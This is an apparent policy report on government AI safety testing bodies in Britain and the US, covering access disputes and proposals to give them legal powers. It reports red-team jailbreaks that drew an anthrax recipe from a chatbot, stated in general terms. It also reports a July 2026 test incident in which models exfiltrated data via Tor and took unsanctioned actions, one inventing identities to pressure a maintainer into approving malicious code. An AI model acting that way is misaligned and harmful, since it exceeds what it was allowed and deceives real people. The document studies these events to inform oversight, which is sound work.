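Test methods can be dangerous too. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to find a way to get that help from it, and a criminal could use the same technique. The Canadian institute generally argues for transparency, but because of this risk it recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods while withholding hazardous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks, according to the UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Keeping test questions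 secret also stops them from entering future models' training data and spoiling the test.

Each of these limits is reasonable, but together they withhold the information that other governments need most urgently. Under Thurnherr's rules, a tester who found dangerous hacking abilities in a model a week before release would not tell the network, even though the model might become available in every member country on the same day. The other members might see the result after release, too late to prepare.

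Thurnherr expects the balance to change if institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information, because they would depend less on companies' goodwill. The security reasons for secrecy would remain. Members could still send each other a brief warning that a model had crossed a certain danger level, which would reveal much less than a full report. But they would first have to agree on the levels and how to measure them.

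### From a shared method to a legal duty

That agreement could be a technical standard, a published specification that anyone can follow. Standards are mostly voluntary, but they can become binding if lawmakers refer to them in regulation, as Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. This is the network's most plausible route to legal force, since it needs no treaty.

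For a cyberattack test, the members would first agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the scoring. A standards organization would then turn the method into a formal standard. Binding authority would come only from the last step, in which a legislature would require developers of frontier models to run the test, set a maximum score, and give a regulator the power to check the results and punish refusal.

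The members have started on the first. In July 2026 they completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose tests hard enough to distinguish between the best models, score every model the same way, and check automated grading against human judgment. It builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency.

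The guide is still far from something a legislature could adopt. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, though AISI expects the network to turn to agents next. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass mark. A company could find that its model is dangerous, release it anyway, and still have followed every instruction.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed in earlier discussions that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. Participants could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. A regulator would need a fairly strict template to compare developers.

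Adoption by a standards organization may be slower still. The main candidates are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, private bodies that share a committee on AI. National delegations have equal votes, but Fort notes that the process is slow and that revisions typically come every five years. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that NIST is trying to speed up the process with "zero drafts" of testing standards.

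Fort suggests choosing the group of countries according to the standard being set. The governments that signed the Seoul Declaration could move quickly on safety thresholds because they have the expertise and fairly similar values, but other countries might not see the result as legitimate. A group that included China would suit plans for responding to incidents. A global committee would have the most legitimacy but the least expertise, and it would be the slowest. For thresholds, the smaller group looks like the better choice, because a global standard could arrive several model generations too late to protect anyone.

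*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) also urged members to seek consensus on safety practices, particularly companies' safety frameworks. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 promised to develop and follow common technical standards. That promise, which is also voluntary, offers another outlet for this work.

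### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. Without it, a developer might have to prove a model safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions, which CSIS describes as inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. CSIS proposes a common scale on which each government chooses its own limit. A country could then accept a foreign score without accepting the other government's decision to allow the model. Accepting that decision would require the two governments to agree on how much risk is tolerable.

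For countries to accept even each other's test scores, the institutes would have to use the same method and settings, and someone would have to check that each institute remained competent. The version tested would have to match the version on sale, including its safeguards. Each country's law would have to let its regulator rely on a foreign test result and reject it if new evidence appeared.

The harder problem is access to the evidence. In the pilot, the three institutes resolved their disagreement over mathematics scores only by reading one another's code and transcripts. Thurnherr would keep such transcripts from the network if the model were unreleased. Recognition before release is therefore most realistic between close allies such as Britain and the United States.

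It would also suit some tests better than others. A hacking test should give much the same result in Tokyo as in Paris, but a test of safeguards in English gives Kenya little evidence of how the model will respond in Swahili. The copyright prompt shows that even a well-translated test can fail under another country's law.

### Which members could make a result binding

The EU could already do so under its AI Act, which also applies in France. South Korea has an AI law too, but a ministry holds the powers, not its institute. The British, American and Japanese institutes have no such powers, and the export controls that the United States used against Fable 5 contain no safety test. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore appear to have no law in force that requires frontier developers to pass such a test. They would need a new statute or a regulator able to use an existing power.

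The EU is the most likely place for one of the network's methods to become mandatory. So far, however, the EU has influenced the network instead. CSIS thought in 2024 that the EU might draw on the network for its code of practice, which was due by May 2025. The network finished its NAAIMES guide more than a year after that deadline, and a footnote in the guide cites the EU code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

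## The UK AI Security Institute and the proposals to give it legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network and tests more unreleased models than any other government body outside the United States, but it has none of the five powers. It can test these models only with the developer's consent, and in September 2026 it became clear that testing can also require the US government's consent.

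### Origin, money and place in government

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak, who says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", announced the institute at Bletchley that November.

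By May 2026 the institute had £360 million of government backing and about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect and track biological threats. AISI's salaries are still far below the industry's. Staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join.

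The institute's remit and place in government have been less secure than its funding. Sunak had wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. According to McKeon's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025), it dropped its focus on bias and freedom of speech and gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that it also began working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticized that partnership as a turn towards military use of models with serious security flaws. Kyle insisted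 that the institute's work would not change.

In July 2026, on his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the science and technology department, which AISI belonged to (Raconteur, *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*). His government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the other departments (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). The move probably helped AISI, since it is now closer to the prime minister. But ministers made both changes without an act of parliament, and unless AISI is given a statutory footing, a less friendly government could shrink or close it just as easily.

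It might also make the institute more answerable to Parliament. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### How a test works

AISI tests models before launch under voluntary agreements in which developers give it access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, working with the British and American institutes to evaluate and strengthen their models' safeguards. But AISI does not learn how the companies train their models.

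The institute then chooses suites of tests, because no single test gives a full picture of a model, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Some tests measure a model's full capabilities, so the testers use a version without the usual safeguards. Others measure the safeguards themselves.

For the second kind, a "red team" plays the attacker. According to the Star, four testers tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, which is slow by past standards. Over several generations of models, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from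 minutes to hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

AISI sends its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. AISI also briefs ministers and security agencies, and publishes some of its results. In April 2026, for example, it published an evaluation of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers cited the evaluation in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*.

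AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test so far, which simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research. OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and AISI ran it without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. The model solved the test without human help in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 in usage costs, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. De Zoete said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

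The simulated company had no security team, so the result does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended network. But the model carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen a model do before, and the institute thinks the model's abilities probably go beyond what the test revealed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

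AISI's tests are quickly becoming obsolete. Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a version of Mythos solved one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A model solved Zero Energy, a test built to be harder, the first time AISI used it.

The institute told Burnham about the Zero Energy result before it published the findings on December 1, 2026. By then the model had been on the market for about two weeks. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards, and that customers had to pass an additional security review to get wider access to its cyber abilities.

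Testing can itself be risky. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The institute reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found ten in which a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it accepted that its own choices had partly made the behavior possible. A government tester therefore needs someone to check its work, especially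 if it will judge how well companies contain their models.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra.

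Anthropic told AISI that no organization outside the United States had access to the model, according to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The company gave AISI no reason, NDTV Profit reports. Publicly, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* describes this as unconfirmed.

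The suspicion looked more plausible three weeks later. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American agencies had already finished their own tests.

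After the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June, the companies had good reason to treat a request as more than a request.

British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the US government and the developers over access in the weeks around the UN General Assembly in New York and a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

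Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. Even an interruption this short can matter, because a pre-deployment test is useful only for a short period. The three September 22 models were already on sale when the request became public, so the access restored in October came too late to test them before release.

Nothing suggests that AISI lost access because it had done poor work or leaked a secret, and it had no legal ground on which to object. Its access depended on both the developer and the developer's government, but it had agreements only with the developer. Britain got its access back through personal diplomacy, which it may have to repeat. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was, according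 to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### The proposals in Parliament and outside it

British governments have been promising a law on the most powerful models for years. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in March 2025 a member of the House of Commons asked about regulatory powers for the institute, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government intended to legislate. By July she sounded less committed. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) quotes her reply to a similar question, in which she said that existing regulators should govern most AI "at the point of use".

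Under that approach, a health regulator regulates AI in hospitals and a financial regulator regulates AI in banks. This makes sense for most products because those regulators know their fields. But it leaves a gap in oversight before a model has users, when AISI does its most important tests.

The incidents of summer 2026 put the policy under pressure. In August Narayan said that binding rules could follow if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) reproduces her letter. The government has still not published a bill. It normally announces new laws in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, and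 Mondaq does not expect the next speech before late 2027.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses of Parliament, made the most complete proposal. It called existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a new act covering AI from development to use. According to Mondaq's summary of the report, the act would come with an independent oversight body and a stronger AISI established in law. OpenAI also wants AI-specific rules in Britain, with AISI at the centre. A company's support for regulation deserves some suspicion, since rules can burden smaller rivals more, but OpenAI already submits its models to the institute, and a legal duty would require its competitors to do the same.

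In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes mandatory testing before release. Ritchie suggests starting from the Seoul commitments, which companies have already made, and argues that they contain most of the necessary principles. Building on them would make a law easier to write and harder for the signatories to oppose. Parliament would still have to settle questions the commitments left to each company, especially where to set the danger thresholds and who decides whether a model has crossed one.

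Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, has gone much further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI capable of causing serious damage to British security, and would let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". A model that solves Zero Energy for $50 could arguably do such damage already, so the ban might cover products now on sale, depending on how a court interpreted the definition. A court is unlikely to have to decide, because Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills rarely become law. The Commons had scheduled its next debate on the bill for November 13.

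The government's own plans centre on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cybersecurity rules and require essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher penalties for those that do not. Narayan promised amendments on AI in a speech on October 12. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they would cover loss of control over AI systems, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and proper reviews afterwards.

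Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI and society, criticized the October plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She pointed out that incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of the incidents.

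Her last point is the most important because an organization can report only the attacks it notices. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health website went undetected and undisclosed for months. A duty to report would work much better if it also applied to developers, who have records of their agents' actions that victims may lack. Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary" does not yet include such a duty.

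AISI is drafting standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated AI research, and risk management. The standards will be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia.

| Power | AISI in December 2026 | What the British proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No; developers volunteer it | Incident reports under the cyber bill, perhaps only from essential services |
| Test without consent | Only models that anyone can download or use | Possible under the human rights committee's new act, if Parliament included it |
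| Set mandatory standards | No; it drafts voluntary ones | Rules under the committee's new act |
| Stop a model | No | A ban on superintelligence and limits on its precursors, under Sobel's bill |
| Punish refusal | No | Penalties under the cyber bill for failing to report attacks |

### Whether the tester should become a regulator

The obvious argument for legal powers is that voluntary cooperation is least reliable when testing matters most. A developer loses little by submitting a harmless model, but has more reason to keep testers away from one that is alarming, behind schedule or politically sensitive. A legal duty would apply equally to both, and cooperative companies would no longer have to suspect that they are helping a rival by going through tests it avoids.

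One argument against giving AISI legal powers is that it learns things from companies that an inspector might not. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham about the prospect of AI systems building their successors, using internal figures from developers. Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days. A company that expected a regulator to use such figures against it would probably have its lawyers review them first, and might share only what it was legally required to.

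I would not, however, put too much weight on candour.

The same letter acknowledges that many of the figures are the developers' own estimates and that outsiders often cannot check whether a company keeps to its own safety limits. Candour did not protect AISI in September, even though it had no powers for anyone to fear.

The worry that legal powers would slow AISI down is stronger. AISI published its first Mythos findings within six days, and it can tell ministers that it is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, as it did in November. A regulator that blocks a product worth billions has to give reasons, hear the company's objections and expect to defend itself in court. If the same people wrote both warnings and legal orders, they might delay a warning until it was strong enough to support an order.

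Legal powers could also hurt recruitment. People accept £145,000 when they could earn far more elsewhere because they want to study the newest models, and fewer might accept it to prepare enforcement cases. But the present arrangement carries a recruitment risk too, because losing access to those models would also put people off.

Most of these problems would shrink if separate bodies handled testing and enforcement, as the human rights committee's proposal seems to allow. British aviation works this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel evidence but does not assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Under a similar arrangement, AISI would gain a right to information and to test models, while another body would set standards, stop releases and impose fines. AISI's researchers could keep publishing uncertain findings, and the oversight body could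 examine failures such as the one in July.

Separating testing from enforcement also has drawbacks. Companies would still be somewhat less candid with AISI, because they would know that a bad result could reach the enforcer. Parliament could limit this problem by requiring AISI to pass on only findings above a set danger level. The handover would also take time, and there is little of it in the week before a release. If a warning from AISI automatically put the release on hold for a few days, the enforcer would have time to decide what to do. With those two provisions, the divided arrangement looks better than either a purely voluntary institute or a single body that does everything.

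Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have AISI depend less on early access. They want it to support Britain's private testing industry, for instance by developing Inspect, its free testing software, and helping to define what testing firms must do to work on critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. This is useful whatever Parliament does, though it would not replace a warning before release. The government could also require certified tests from its own AI suppliers by contract.

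### How far a British statute could reach

Parliament can readily impose duties on a company's British offices and staff. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. For a model on servers in the United States, the practical tool is to make accepting tests a condition of selling the model in Britain. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, has suggested something similar, making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

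The condition would work on a developer that wants British customers and whose own government does not object. Most releases fit that description, so the condition would be worth having. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. It also would not cover models that developers keep in-house. AISI warned in its November letter that developers increasingly use their strongest systems internally for months before release, and may never sell some of them.

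A direct conflict with American law would be harder still. If the US government forbade a company to give foreigners access to a model and the British government demanded access for AISI, the company would almost certainly obey the US, where it has most of its people and computers. Britain could then block the model's sale in Britain, but this would also hurt Britain. Its government has used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own systems, and British companies would lose tools that their foreign competitors kept. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so the threat would put less pressure on companies.

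In such cases Britain needs an agreement with the United States, whatever British law says. Burnham hopes to reach a wider agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in November 2027.

### A dangerous model a week before release

Suppose AISI finds, a week before launch, that a model gives serious help with cyberattacks, and the developer still plans to release it. The institute can send the company its evidence and propose safeguards. It can alert the prime minister and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can tell hospitals and energy companies to prepare. Ministers can call the company's chief executive, and perhaps the White House. Publishing the finding would add pressure, but AISI might then lose access to the company's next model.

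None of them can order the developer to wait. Britain's data protection, competition and online safety regulators might act later if the model broke a rule in their fields, but none appears to have a general power to hold back a dangerous model. The cyber bill would not change this, since its reporting duty begins after an attack.

In practice the developer would often cooperate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, though British law did not require it to. AISI would have had no finding to send about a model like Mythos 5.1, which it did not receive before release.

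## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the bills to create a federal regulator

Most of the models Britain wants to test come from American companies, and in June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models from two of those companies. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has none of the five powers and played little part in either decision. The government relied on an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes and on the president's influence over companies.

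### A testing centre without a statute

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's NIST, began in November 2023 under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, in keeping with a wider turn against regulation. That same week, the Senate Commerce Committee was trying to make some broadband funding conditional on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

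The centre has continued the institute's testing. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the centre also has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Companies submit models voluntarily, and the centre evaluates them and gives feedback. It also tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that no statute sets out these duties. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on the centre's findings.

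CAISI has about $15 million this year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI does have expertise, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intent.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department deleted a description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

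The ban on publishing is probably the most damaging of these steps. A body that can only advise relies on others knowing what it found, since companies feel no public pressure to fix weaknesses nobody has heard of. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings privately, but outsiders can no longer tell.

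### Who restricted Fable and GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department issued the June 12 order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence.

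CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its new head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Neither seems to have affected the outcome much. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with the company to restore access.

OpenAI never received a comparable order. The White House reportedly pressed the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, then approved the release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that the restrictions on both companies ended within weeks through informal negotiations.

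| Action in 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to new models, June | The president | Executive order; voluntary for companies | A company can decline |
| Limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department, after a contest in the White House | Export control law | Very limited |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | The White House | Informal pressure | No formal order to appeal against |

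Companies have only a weak right of appeal, even against a formal order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agency actions. A company can ask the department to reconsider, or argue in court that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it cannot use the usual procedure to ask a judge whether the decision was reasonable. A company that gives in to a telephone call from the White House has even less basis for a legal challenge.

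This way of governing is fast. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call it "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary rulemaking.

It also leaves room for favouritism. Anthropic, which the administration disliked, received a formal order with a threat of criminal penalties, while OpenAI received informal pressure. The models may have differed enough to justify the different treatment, but nobody outside the government can check without published assessments from CAISI.

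### The executive order on early access

The June executive order on voluntary vetting was supposed to make government review more regular. The detailed framework was nearly ready by late July, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it covered and whether it was truly voluntary.

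After the order against Anthropic, companies had good reason to doubt that cooperating with the government was voluntary. In September, the White House had enough influence to ask developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring government approval for every advanced model would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

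CAISI may regain some influence under the framework, since the administration reportedly plans to give it a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. But the White House could take that role away as easily as it removed Burns.

### The White House Accord

In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower AI development. Trump responded by calling fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

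The accord and its follow-up rely on four layers of control: internal standards, technical controls on the models, internal auditors and external auditors. On December 3 the administration met the companies and set deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. By December 31 the companies must hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. They must put minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

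The technical controls, clearly a response to the summer's break-ins, are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". But December 31 is only the deadline for a plan, so a company can meet it without installing any controls.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, but the accord contains no penalties. If a company hires no auditor, or ignores its auditor's findings, the accord gives no agency a right to fine the company or hold back its model. The companies write their own internal standards. They also choose and pay the external auditor, who therefore has a financial reason not to be too demanding.

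Under the accord, unlike the Seoul commitments, the companies made their promises to the government that has legal authority over most of them. That government called them back two months later to set deadlines, and it could still use export controls. This makes the companies more likely to meet the deadlines, but it does not improve the audits.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, objects that the industry has "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself. A company that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to one that does not. Each company may therefore want a rule that binds all of them but be unwilling to act first. The September calls for a slowdown support his view, because the heads of competing companies said publicly that development was too fast while their companies continued it.

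### The state laws already in force

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

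California now legally requires large developers to publish a framework, which was the central promise of the Seoul commitments. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state therefore has two of the five powers over these developers, because it can demand some information and punish a refusal. But the companies still write the frameworks, and the law doesn't let any official test a model without consent or stop a release.

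California may go much further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training to release, and have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

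OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a state shutdown order could reach the models they use in-house as well as those they sell. The recommendations need new legislation, but they come closer to all five powers than anything else an American government has proposed for itself, apart from the strongest of the federal bills.

The White House has worked against such laws elsewhere. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican lawmaker's AI safety bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

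### From one large draft to three bills

A federal law could override state laws, which is called preemption. In 2026, disputes over preemption delayed AI safety legislation in Congress more than disputes over the safety rules did.

On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorized $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, with fines for those that refused.

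The draft was in some ways stricter than the state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company would have had to report some safety incidents even if they caused no harm. The summer's break-ins might therefore have counted, though they caused nothing close to the deaths or financial losses in the state laws. But the draft would also have frozen state laws on model development for three years. The Utah bill's sponsor objected in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of the freeze.

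The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, which cleared the House Science Committee over the summer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the full House by mid-September. The frontier safety rules went to another committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on July 23.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, as late as September, a Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. By early December the politics had changed, and Hashim and colleagues find that none of the three serious bills they compare would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a testing regime, and would let the government block dangerous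 models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
| Stage | Introduced in July; revision outlined on November 19 | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft released on December 2 |
| Who tests | Independent organizations with a government licence | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
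| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A model needs approval before release | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Power to block | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Refusal of approval | Refusal of release; emergency order |

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent organizations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

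Unlike the order against Fable 5, such an order would have a clear route of appeal. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the decision. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out this procedure for the July version.

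That version also let federal officials restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. The Commerce Department could presumably still use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, but it could no longer use them as a substitute for a safety law. This would protect developers from a repeat of June 12. It would also remove the only tool that has worked so far, so the government would need to be able to rely on the emergency order.

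The bill's weakness is its handling of risks that an audit might find but that fall short of an emergency. A model could make cyberattacks much easier without presenting an imminent catastrophe, and the bill sets no federal safety standard that the model would have to meet. The June draft that the bill is based on did not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations.

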